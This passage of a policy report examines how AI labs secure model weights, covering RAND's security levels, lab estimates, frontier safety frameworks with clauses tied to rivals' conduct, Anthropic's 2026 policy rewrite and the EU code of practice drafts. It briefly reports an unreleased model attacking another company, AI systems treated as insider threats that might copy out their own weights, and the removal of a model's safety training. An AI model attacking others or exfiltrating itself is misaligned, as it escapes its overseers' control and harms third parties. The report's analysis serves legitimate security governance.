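RAND still had a good reason to propose fixed levels. General security frameworks have moved towards letting each organisation define its own requirements, which works well when losses fall mainly on the organisation itself. RAND points out that companies left to themselves can reach very different ideas of what adequate security means, which is a problem when a theft would harm the wider public. The pledge has this weakness. Under fixed levels, though, a company may work through the list and neglect a danger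 particular to it.

### Where the labs stand

Labs have not published ratings that outsiders could verify, so the available figures are personal estimates and one leaked assessment. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and then ran the research group Palisade, gave one of the earliest estimates in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), and called it an "informed guess". Lisa Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, with Phil Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology. She gave another estimate in *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk about data centres and model weights, and said that it was her own and that nobody had stated such figures publicly.

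| Source | Date | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish | February 2024 | Most labs between SL2 and SL3 | Personal guess by a former lab security employee |
| Thiergart | May 2025 | Most labs finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, perhaps a few starting on SL4, some much lower | Personal estimate from contact with the companies |
| Financial Times | 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 | Security reviews, according to two people familiar with the matter |

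These estimates suggest that the leading labs were around SL2 or SL3 for the whole period and improved by less than one level. They are not a proper measurement, because the three sources used different evidence and a phrase such as "between SL2 and SL3" could describe a company that lacks two minor measures or one that lacks twenty. The estimates may also not be independent, since people who work on AI security talk to one another. Their agreement is reassuring mainly because the Financial Times report, which drew on reviews of actual companies, fits the earlier guesses.

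There are signs that some labs had not reached even SL2. Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops in 2025, although she expected labs to phase this out. The SL2 benchmark rules out laptops, so a lab that allowed this had not fully met SL2. She also described how an engineer at Google, which many people regard as one of the best companies at security, took more than 500 documents about chip design. That theft did not involve weights, but it is the kind of insider attack that SL3 should make difficult.

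Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures needed for the lower levels of protection for methods. Their levels 1 and 2 include the corresponding levels for weights, so this weakly supports the view that SL2 is normal among frontier labs.

If most labs were already past SL2 in early 2024, they were doing more than the pledge's wording on access and storage required, since a company could satisfy that wording at SL1. The wording could have improved security only at a lab that was well behind. SL4, the lowest level meant to resist state attackers, was one or two levels above practice at the time and three above what the pledge required on access and storage.

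A lab's security level can also fall without the lab changing anything, because the level describes how its defences compare with its attackers' abilities. Thiergart pointed out that in May 2025 somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. RAND's scores estimate what attackers could do at the time of the study. If AI lets ten criminals do the work of a hundred, defences that once stopped OC3 may stop only OC2, and a minimum written as a list of measures would give less protection even if the list stayed the same.

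### Which level a model needs

RAND does not say which level a given model needs. That depends on how much harm a stolen copy could do and who would try to steal it. People who argue for the highest levels mostly start with who would try to steal the model. Ladish thought it realistic to expect the most capable states to make the top AI companies high-priority targets, so he concluded that those companies would need SL5. He thought SL4 might be enough for a company that was, say, number 400 on China's list of targets.

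He also argued that safety training would offer little protection after a theft. His group spent a few hundred dollars to remove it from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. A developer's careful plans for handling a dangerous model work only if whoever holds the weights follows them, and a government that feels enough pressure to steal a model is unlikely to follow them.

These arguments concern future models more than those of 2024. In an interview about the 2023 interim version of the RAND study, in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Nevo said he was less worried about what models could already do than about what was coming. He found it plausible that models would matter significantly to national security within two years. Strong security also takes years to build, so a lab that waits until a model clearly needs SL5 will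 probably train that model long before it can protect it.

Others tie a security level to a particular AI capability. In a discussion of *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, one commenter argued that a lab would want SL5 for its weights once AI made AI research ten times faster, and soon afterwards the same protection for its methods and against unauthorised use inside the company. The commenter distinguished two meanings of "ten times faster". If AI makes progress itself ten times faster, a stolen copy would let the thief speed up too. If AI only does ten times as much of the labour, other bottlenecks may still hold research back, and theft may not be the most important danger. The commenter would want SL5 in both cases, but the argument is much stronger in the first.

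Anthropic uses one threshold for AI that can help with weapons of mass destruction and another for AI that can automate the work of a junior researcher. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher replied to a claim that these abilities do not make theft much more dangerous. He argued that a government might steal a model simply because it was valuable, and that the copy could then spread widely and reach people who would use it for weapons. An AI that could do more than a junior researcher might also speed up the research of less careful developers.

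Greenblatt also made a point that applies to any rule that raises security in steps. Anthropic's scheme requires one grade of security from one threshold up to the next, so the lower grade has to be good enough for a model just short of the higher threshold. Suppose a shared minimum required SL3 for models that could help a novice with a weapon and SL4 for models that could help an expert. The SL3 rule would have to protect a model almost able to help an expert, and drafters who considered only the weakest model it covered would set it too low. He added that even Anthropic's next grade would not hold against a high-effort attack by a state.

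Thiergart made a different case for SL5 that would apply even if Chinese labs caught up and had less reason to steal. Two countries with equally good AI might try to sabotage each other's systems, and if AI was by then doing much of the research, the victim might never recover its position. This is a reasonable argument for strong security, but it does not quite support SL5 as RAND defined it, because RAND designed its levels to prevent theft and excluded attacks that damage or disable a model. Many of the same defences would help against both, but a lab at SL5 could still be vulnerable to sabotage.

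None of these authors has shown that a particular ability requires a particular security level, and perhaps nobody could, because the answer depends on what foreign governments decide to do. The argument from attackers is the most convincing. It assumes only that strong states will want the best models, so it needs no forecast of exactly what the models will do. It also implies a high security level for every leading lab, including one that considers its own model harmless.

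### Whether anyone can reach SL5

In 2024 RAND stated that SL5 was not yet possible. It did not think ready-made products and standard industry methods could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the SL5 measures still had to be developed, although RAND left out any that needed new scientific research or might prove impossible. It expected parts of the work to take years and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community.

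The copies of a model that serve customers are the hardest to secure. A lab can put its other copies on an isolated network, but a model that answers the public has to be reachable from the internet. RAND recommended developing devices that would hold the weights and allow only the few operations needed to run the model. Until such devices exist, a lab that wants SL5 may have to stop selling access to the model. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab could run a model for users at SL5 at all.

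Ladish considered the problem one of the most tractable in AI safety because it required no fundamental discoveries. But he guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget, and stressed that this was not a careful estimate. Citing RAND's interim report, he added that the research and development could take as long as five years, though he hoped it would take less.

With costs like these, a company that paid for SL5 on its own would fall behind rivals that spent the money on better models. Ladish expected commercial incentives to take companies to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4, but no further. In the terms of Underdal's law, the strictest voluntary minimum a lab would accept would be SL4 or lower. Ladish proposed a partnership in which government supplied resources and expertise and companies supplied their knowledge of AI, though he accepted that government involvement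 had its own risks.

Thiergart gave several examples of why government security methods would not transfer easily to the labs. A large share of the labs' technical staff are not American citizens, and the usual security clearances take too long for the industry. Dividing information among small groups, as secret government programmes do, would slow research more than the labs could accept, and few engineers would move to a remote site next to a data centre. She wanted the government to adapt its methods where possible and to reward companies that reached SL4 or SL5, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. Her task force aimed to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years, and in 2026 it had a draft standard.

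Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect levels 4 and 5 to change how organisations work. They recommend that a company that may need those levels start planning now for whatever takes longest, such as buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, even if it would not finish for years. RAND had earlier advised completing one level before spending heavily on the next, and working on both at once only if time was short.

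Some security experts object to the whole idea of SL5. RAND reports that opinions among those it consulted ranged from thinking the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. History supports the pessimists more. Attackers have breached American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, both of which had strong reasons to protect themselves. China obtained many of the designs for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost the United States more than $50 billion, by Ladish's account. The thieves started with the less secure of the many companies working on the aircraft.

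RAND concedes part of this objection in its definition of SL5, which does not promise perfect protection. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, whereas a system at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones. Ladish also argued that strong states can compromise almost any target but have to choose among them, since each secret flaw they use may become known and stop working. Better defences force a state to use more of its best methods on one theft, so it may choose another target or take longer. Delay is useful because a stolen model loses value as newer ones appear.

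This answer is good for most targets but weaker for a lab with the best model in the world. A state that considers such a model important enough will give it one of its few top-priority operations, and raising the price will not deter an attacker who is willing to spend a billion dollars. A company may also find full isolation too expensive, adopt something weaker and call it SL5. The objection does not apply to SL4 in the same way, because even if every OC5 operation succeeds, a lab at SL4 would still stop most ordinary state operations, which the strongest countries can each run more than 100 times a year.

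## Company safety frameworks since 2024 and their clauses about rivals

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the same month RAND published its five levels. They included xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, none of which had signed the White House pledge. Four more companies joined later.

The promise to protect model weights became weaker as more companies signed. The 2023 pledge combined a promise to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards with three duties on access, insiders and storage. The Seoul text keeps the promise to invest, in nearly the same words, but drops the three duties. ETO's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from a public archive of AI policy documents, lists the promise among "current best practices". Despite the word "best", signatories don't have to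 match the most careful lab. They commit only to investing, which any of them could claim to be doing already.

The Seoul commitments were stricter about dangerous models than the White House pledge. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that ties its safeguards to what its models can do. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the companies set the thresholds themselves. One lab could tighten its security once a model can help a novice make a known weapon, while another could wait until a model can help an expert invent a new one. Both would keep the promise, though the second might train several more models under weak protection. The signatories agreed to consult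 governments about the thresholds, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, called for an international agreement on them.

### What five frontier labs promise about their weights

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and all except South Korea's Naver covered the security of model weights. The five American frontier labs made very different promises.

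| Lab and date of wording | Attacker or level | Force of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its own ASL-3 standard, which leaves out state programmes that specifically target the company | Promised whatever rivals do |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | About SL4 for more dangerous models | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | About SL2 to about SL4, depending on the model's abilities | Recommended |
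| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "High" standard that names no attacker | Required once a model crosses a threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "Critical" standard, not yet written | Development stops until OpenAI writes it |
| Meta, 2025 | Hacking and theft in general | As far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI, 2025 | Motivated attackers who do not work for a state | Described as already in place |

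Only Google DeepMind and Anthropic use RAND's scale, and both present SL4 as a recommendation. DeepMind recommends it only for AI that can do AI research with almost no human involvement, and recommends about SL3 for slightly less able systems. Meta's wording allows it to stop adding protection when that becomes too expensive, as a business would with any other trade secret. xAI's promise does not cover state attackers.

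Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but the two differ on insiders. RAND's SL3 should probably stop both criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Anthropic changed ASL-3 in May 2025, the month it first put the standard into effect. The earlier wording excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state from the threats it covered, while the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders. Critics suspected that Anthropic had loosened the standard because it would soon have to meet it.

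The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a different reason for excluding insiders. ASL-3 addresses the danger that many people without expertise will get help with weapons from an unguarded model. This is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's refusals than through theft of the weights, which few employees could carry out. The argument is fair for that danger, but it is a weaker reason to exclude insiders from a security standard, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account or laptop has the same access as the employee.

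On paper, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the strictest of the five. It defines High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High must have matching security controls, even during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI can therefore end the halt by writing the standard, which it would have to do while a valuable model was waiting.

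On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's Astra model as Critical for cyberattacks, the first OpenAI model at that level. OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework by then, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold, and stopped many Astra-related projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI accepted these delays without waiting for rivals to do the same. But the pauses followed a breach in which one of its unreleased models had attacked another company, so they are better evidence that OpenAI feared what its models might do than that it feared theft.

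Outside checks are weak everywhere. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds accountability measures in all twelve frameworks, but it counts intentions and internal oversight as well as outside review. OpenAI has promised to publish summaries of its security audit results. It also says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, that its security programme follows ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security, and that independent assessments confirm its controls work. Such certificates show that a company manages security in an orderly way, but they are not tied to a particular class of attacker.

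Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures, but the review does not cover results. Anthropic also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders must review this report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

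Three of the five labs have published what this report calls a matching clause, a passage saying that they may do less if others do less. OpenAI's has the most conditions. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to "rigorously confirm" that this had happened and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's.

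Google DeepMind's clause has no such conditions. Its 2025 framework describes the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Whether DeepMind adopts them may depend on whether organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols".

Anthropic also had such a clause until February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) addressed what would happen if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the American government to regulate.

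A framework's thresholds can also depend on rivals. Meta measures danger by how far its AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but "uniquely" is ambiguous. If Meta compares its model with everything else available, including rivals' models, a rival's careless release could keep Meta below its own threshold, because Meta's model would no longer be the only one able to help cause the catastrophe. If Meta compares AI only with ordinary tools, rivals' releases make no difference.

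Other labs have closed this gap by fixing the comparison in the past, so their thresholds don't move when more dangerous models come onto the market. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons refers to the best models of 2023.

### How one careless lab can lower the rest

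The five imaginary labs from the chapter on consensus illustrate how matching clauses work. Lab A protects its weights at 20 on the 100-point scale, D at 60 and E at 70. Suppose D and E have each published a framework that calls for 75 once a model can help someone make a biological weapon. E's framework has a clause like OpenAI's, and D's has one like DeepMind's.

1. Lab A builds such a model and releases it with its protection still at 20. It has set its own threshold higher, so it breaks no promise.
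2. Lab E confirms what A has done. A thief who wants this ability can now get it from A, so E concludes that staying at 70 would add little to the overall risk, and it announces that it won't move to 75.
3. Lab D sees that neither A nor E has reached 75. Its own clause has no further conditions, so it stays at 60 and could even go lower.

No lab reaches 75, although two had planned to, and this happens without Lab A vetoing anything or even attending a meeting. The outcome is worse than under the consensus rule, where A would at least have agreed to 30, making the easiest weights to steal safer. Lab E's decision also gives D a second reason to hold back, so when one lab uses its clause, it becomes easier for the next lab to use its own.

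OpenAI's last condition limits the damage, since E could never go down to A's level, but DeepMind's clause sets no minimum. Both clauses only permit a lab to do less, so Lab E might still go to 75 to protect its own trade secrets, or because its staff would object if it didn't.

The clauses respond to what a rival does, so at first the lab that matters is the least protected one with a comparable model. Like Ash, the badly protected company in the first chapter's example, that lab might gladly accept a strict rule that bound everyone, but a matching clause treats it the same as a lab that refuses to do more. A negotiation could separate the two, because the willing lab would agree to improve.

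OpenAI's clause is hard to use because labs publish little about their security. OpenAI would struggle to confirm rigorously that a rival's weights were poorly guarded. It could much more easily confirm that a rival had released a model without safeguards against misuse, because anyone can test a released model.

### Whether one lab's restraint changes anything

The labs defend these clauses by arguing that a single company can do little about a danger that many companies create. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic adds that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

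The strength of this argument depends on how thieves choose targets. Suppose three labs have equally capable models, and each has a 30 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. If thieves attack all three independently, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 66 percent. If one lab cuts its own chance to 5 percent, the total falls to about 53 percent. If all three do, it falls to about 14 percent. One lab's effort helps, but most of the benefit requires all three to act. If a single thief goes only for the easiest target, one lab's effort does not reduce the risk, because the other two are still at 30 percent.

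The argument fails for a lab with the best model, because nobody can steal an equivalent elsewhere. That lab's security therefore matters most, and it has the least excuse for weak protections.

Anthropic's argument is also more convincing about pausing than about security. A lab that stops training falls behind every week. A lab that moves from SL2 to SL3 mostly spends money and inconveniences some of its researchers, and it protects its own trade secrets better. At SL4 and SL5, isolation slows research a great deal, so the two cases become similar. SL4 is also where the labs' promises turn into recommendations. Each lab that uses the argument helps make it true, because it is one of the rivals that the others point to.

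### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. That commitment was still in the 2025 version. The first version, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

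Anthropic also divided the policy in two. One column of a table lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic moved RAND's SL4 into the industry column without lowering any protection it already had. It did give up the 2025 policy's promise of a higher future standard to protect weights against states, though it had never written the details of that standard.

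The July 2026 version of Anthropic's framework recommends stronger security for the industry than the company promises for itself. For a model that could replace a scarce expert in creating a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends security at roughly SL4, but promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. For a model that could automate AI research, it again recommends about SL4, but promises ambitious research projects to find ways of resisting the world's best-resourced attackers. The recommended level also depends on who is still a threat. Anthropic writes that companies and countries under a credible shared safety regime would not need to defend their model weights against each other.

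An appendix describes three situations in which what Anthropic does depends on what its competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or would double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor soon will | It delays development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
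| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | It matches or exceeds their protection, and delays until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | It makes a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily delay |

None of these clauses commits a company to delay when several labs are close together and one of them is careless, which may be the most common case. One careless lab is enough to rule out the second situation, which requires every relevant competitor to be careful. Anthropic has in effect written a consensus rule into its policy, and the least careful leading lab holds the veto. Labs well behind the leaders have no veto, just as in Underdal's account a country has none if the treaty can do without it.

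The rewrite also reversed the burden of proof. OpenAI's clause sets a strict requirement that loosens if there is evidence of a careless rival, while Anthropic's second promise requires a delay only if there is evidence that rivals are careful. When labs keep their security secret, both kinds of evidence will usually be missing, so OpenAI's strict requirement will stay in force and Anthropic won't have to delay.

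Still, in the new policy, unlike the older ones, Anthropic states publicly both what it would do alone and what it would accept if its rivals did the same. The second standard is much stricter, which makes the policy a real example of the difference between a company's current practice and its acceptance limit. Anthropic risks little by making this statement while its rivals are unlikely to meet the condition, so it does not prove that the company would sign a binding minimum at SL4. It does make it harder for Anthropic to oppose one.

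Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even when its policy did not require it.

### Whether rivals follow a stricter lab

If a strict lab pulled others up, a shared minimum might rise without any agreement. The best evidence for this is that other labs published safety frameworks after Anthropic released the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed three months later and Google DeepMind in May 2024, both before the Seoul summit. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had one, but by then the Seoul commitments, California's new law and the European code of practice had all asked for them.

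Labs also copy each other's methods. OpenAI's 2025 framework says in a footnote that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and in another that Meta's framework informed its criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

It is much less clear whether any lab raised its security because another had done so. Anthropic put its ASL-3 standard into effect in May 2025, and in July OpenAI first applied its High safeguards for biology, to ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI would probably have taken this step when its models became capable enough even if Anthropic had not acted, because it had already published the framework requiring those safeguards in April.

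The labs' security measures have become more alike. In 2024 Anthropic listed the controls it planned for ASL-3, including approval by more than one person for access to the weights, research tools that give no direct access to them, and fake weights as bait for intruders. OpenAI's governance framework now also lists approval by several people, along with encryption and detailed logs. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on how the labs protect their unreleased models, describes two further steps by Anthropic towards SL4: letting only approved software run, and limiting how much data can leave its network. It also cites some evidence that OpenAI is doing something similar, with less public detail. RAND had recommended most of these measures to all the labs, and they face the same attackers, so they could have adopted the measures independently.

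Two of Anthropic's promises, the second and third, could make it follow its rivals to higher safety standards. The second takes effect only when every relevant competitor is careful. The third commits Anthropic to a significant effort to match a better safeguard used by even one competitor, but only if Anthropic could copy it at a similar or lower cost and has strong evidence that the competitor uses it.

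Anthropic's example may also be weaker now because of a security incident. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day the company launched a programme giving selected partners access to it. Using a model is not the same as copying its weights, but the essay rates the labs' security at broadly SL3 and treats this incident and two accidental leaks at Anthropic as signs of a low baseline.

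### No plan for the strongest attackers

Critics of the labs object that the frameworks require SL4 at most, even for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. If a state could steal such a model immediately, they argue, its developer would have to race a rival with the same model and could not take the time to be careful. They accept that labs do not need SL5 yet. But preparing for it probably takes a couple of years however much a company spends, so they want labs to start preparing now to switch to it quickly, beginning with the work that AI will not soon be able to do for them.

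The critics agreed with the labs that security this strong requires coordination, and added that labs cannot easily prove to each other how secure they are. The critics therefore asked each lab to state what security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, and to acknowledge openly when it fell short.

Anthropic's industry column does the first of these, though it names SL4 where the critics want SL5. Its risk reports are meant to do part of the second, since Anthropic has promised to discuss in them whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. By April 2026 Anthropic had also started the research projects on resisting the strongest attackers, the kind of preparation the critics wanted, although such projects may not produce any protection. OpenAI planned to stop if a model reached Critical until it had a standard, but its 2025 framework did not specify which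 attackers that standard would have to withstand.

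## Codes and laws since 2024 that set or avoid a security level

The European Union came closer than any other government to writing one of RAND's levels into a shared minimum. Two successive drafts of its code of practice for general-purpose AI named SL3, the level designed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but the drafters removed it from the final text of July 2025. They published every version, so outsiders can see how the security commitment changed before companies signed, which they cannot do for the White House pledge.

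Article 55 of the EU's AI Act obliges companies with the most capable models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. It doesn't define "adequate". Legislators left that to the code, which companies could comment on and then choose whether to sign.

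The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, chose independent experts without financial interests in the industry to write the code. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, which covered security. Companies could send comments and attend workshops held for them, but they had no vote, so no single company could block a sentence. They could still refuse to sign, and the code would have been useless without signatures.

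### How SL3 entered the code and left it

The European Commission published the first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). The draft set no security level, and its drafters asked readers which cybersecurity standards should apply at each degree of risk (Mondaq, *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024).

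The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published five weeks after the first, was more concrete, as some readers had wanted. It required companies to protect their weights and unpublished research methods "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark", which meant stopping insiders and well-resourced groups that did not work for a state. It encouraged, but did not require, companies to aim for SL4 or above if they expected states to try to steal from them. The drafters wrote that they considered SL3 appropriate and expected feedback on it.

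The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 11 March 2025, called for "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". It moved higher goals such as SL4 and SL5 from encouragement to commitment, to apply where separate, more detailed measures specified. It also added AI systems to the insider threats that companies had to guard against.

The change from "benchmark" to "goal" gave companies more room, because an auditor can check the measures in RAND's benchmark, but a company can argue that it has reached a goal in its own way. The words "or equivalent" loosened the requirement further. So although the third draft was stricter about states, it was looser about how a company proved that it had reached SL3.

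The drafters also dropped the second draft's numerical targets, one of which would have required the listed protections on 100 percent of the copies of a company's unreleased weights.

Under the final text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), each company writes its own "Security Goal", a statement of which attackers its defences should stop. The goal has to cover outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. RAND's levels remain only as an example of guidance that a company can compare itself with when it reports to the AI Office.

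| Version | Level | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; the drafters asked for suggestions | Left open |
| December 2024 | SL3 benchmark; SL4 or above encouraged against states | Well-resourced non-state groups and insiders |
| March 2025 | At least the SL3 goal or equivalent; SL4 or SL5 in specified cases | The same, with AI systems counted as possible insiders |
| July 2025 | None | Each company names them; it must include non-state outsiders and insiders |

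The final text still doesn't let signatories plan only for outsiders and ignore their own staff. But it no longer includes the description "well-resourced", so a teenager and a ransomware gang both count as outsiders who do not work for a state. Each company also decides which other attackers it expects. A lab that hires from intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies would struggle to tell the AI Office that it expects none, while a lab that hasn't looked for spies could more easily make that claim.

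METR wrote a sample safety framework for companies to copy. The first version, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, drew mainly on the third draft of the code and set security of at least SL3. In August 2025, METR (2025) rebuilt the sample on the final code, and its summary of security measures refers only to protection "against threat actors". A company that copied the newer version would still have to decide which attackers to protect against.

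### What else changed between the drafts

An appendix to the code lists 25 security objectives, with measures for reaching each one. Companies must keep a register of every place where they store weights, encrypt the copies, recheck at least every six months who may use them, and run background checks on staff who could reach them. They must also limit how many people can reach the weights by routes the company has not specially secured. These requirements are far more specific than the White House pledge. The list also includes limits on how much data can leave a system, which RAND puts at SL3, and integrity tests for staff, which RAND puts at SL4. A company that did everything on the list would be doing much of what RAND recommends for SL3, but nobody would have the authority to confirm that it had reached a level.

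But several of the measures apply only "as appropriate". One is confidential computing, which RAND puts at SL4. The second draft required it "once available and practical", a condition outsiders could judge.

Outside checks became weaker too. The second draft required frequent security reviews by an accredited third party. The final text requires independent reviews if a company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company judges that itself. Labs with large security teams are the most likely to consider themselves exempt, and they also have the most valuable weights.

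Research methods lost their explicit protection in the final text. The second and third drafts covered both model weights and a company's unpublished insights into how to train models, but the detailed list in the final appendix concentrates on the weights. This is a loss because a stolen method can stay useful longer than a stolen model.

The drafters also made some parts stricter or clearer. Companies must keep models in isolated environments so that an AI system cannot copy its own weights out, and must check training data for tampering. They must protect a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them, which settles the ambiguity over "unreleased" in the White House pledge. A company must also send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of a serious breach, including the theft of weights. The White House pledge did not require such reports.

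Before or shortly after putting a model on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office a report with its Security Goal, its security measures and an explanation of how the measures meet the goal. It may black out parts of the report only for reasons of national security law. The AI Office can therefore compare the goals of all the signatories, which outsiders cannot do with the labs' published frameworks. This could raise the goals over time if the AI Office asks the company with the least ambitious goal to explain its choice.

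### The exemption for models weaker than an open one

A model is exempt from the entire security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one already available for free.

The code's exemption has a similar effect to the matching clauses in the labs' own frameworks, because one developer's choice can lower what the code requires of others. Suppose six companies have models that score 90, 85, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a measure of ability, and a Chinese developer then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75. The companies at 70, 60 and 50 no longer have to protect those models under the code, but the three leaders still do. The exemption is a much better rule than a matching clause because it releases a lab only when the ability is already public, whereas a matching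 clause can release a lab because a rival is careless with secret weights.

The meaning of "inferior" is less clear for models with uneven abilities. A small model trained on biology could be worse than the best open model at nearly everything but better at designing a virus, and a company could read the exemption as covering it. The sensible reading is that a model must be inferior in the abilities that make it dangerous, but the drafters did not specify this.

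### What companies and campaigners asked for

By the time the second draft of the EU AI Act Code of Practice was out, campaigners were pressing for stricter and more detailed duties. Companies replied that the duties were unfeasible or went beyond the AI Act, according to *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The drafters received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second.

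In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage considered the most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies. He worked on policy at OpenAI until late 2024, so he knew what a large lab can do. His judgment covered the whole draft, not only its reference to SL3.

The third draft drew complaints from both industry and researchers. The day after it came out, Kroet (2025) reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* that the technology sector was still unhappy. Bryson (2025), an academic who studies AI governance, asked in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act* why the main commitment covered only attackers who do not work for a state. The question was fair, because governments are the well-funded attackers most likely to steal the world's most capable models. The Ada Lovelace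 Institute, a British research body, commented that the draft largely drew on what companies were already doing.

The institute was judging the whole draft, most of which concerned testing and reporting. For the security of model weights alone, estimates at the time put most leading labs between SL2 and SL3. An SL3 minimum would therefore have required a modest improvement from most of them and a large one from any that lagged behind. The final text might require no improvement, depending on the goal a company writes. That could matter outside Europe too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the final chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, might indicate the norms that will shape what is expected of frontier developers worldwide.

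The drafters may have removed SL3 because companies objected, since industry complained loudly in March and the level was gone by July. But I know of no public record that ties the deletion to a particular company's objection. If the White House's drafts had shown the same pattern, with a named attacker replaced by each company's own judgment, that would have been strong evidence of a veto. The code's drafters also had reasonable grounds of their own for the change. RAND itself had written that its benchmarks were not a compliance regime. The third draft's principles advised against unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics", and a level from an American research organisation is arguably one. A list of 25 objectives in the code's own words may also be easier to enforce than a reference to someone else's report.

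None of these reasons explains why the drafters also removed "well-resourced". They could have dropped RAND's name and still kept the requirements for accredited outside reviews and for defences against well-funded criminals. Pressure to make the code easier to sign explains all three changes, so it was probably part of the cause.
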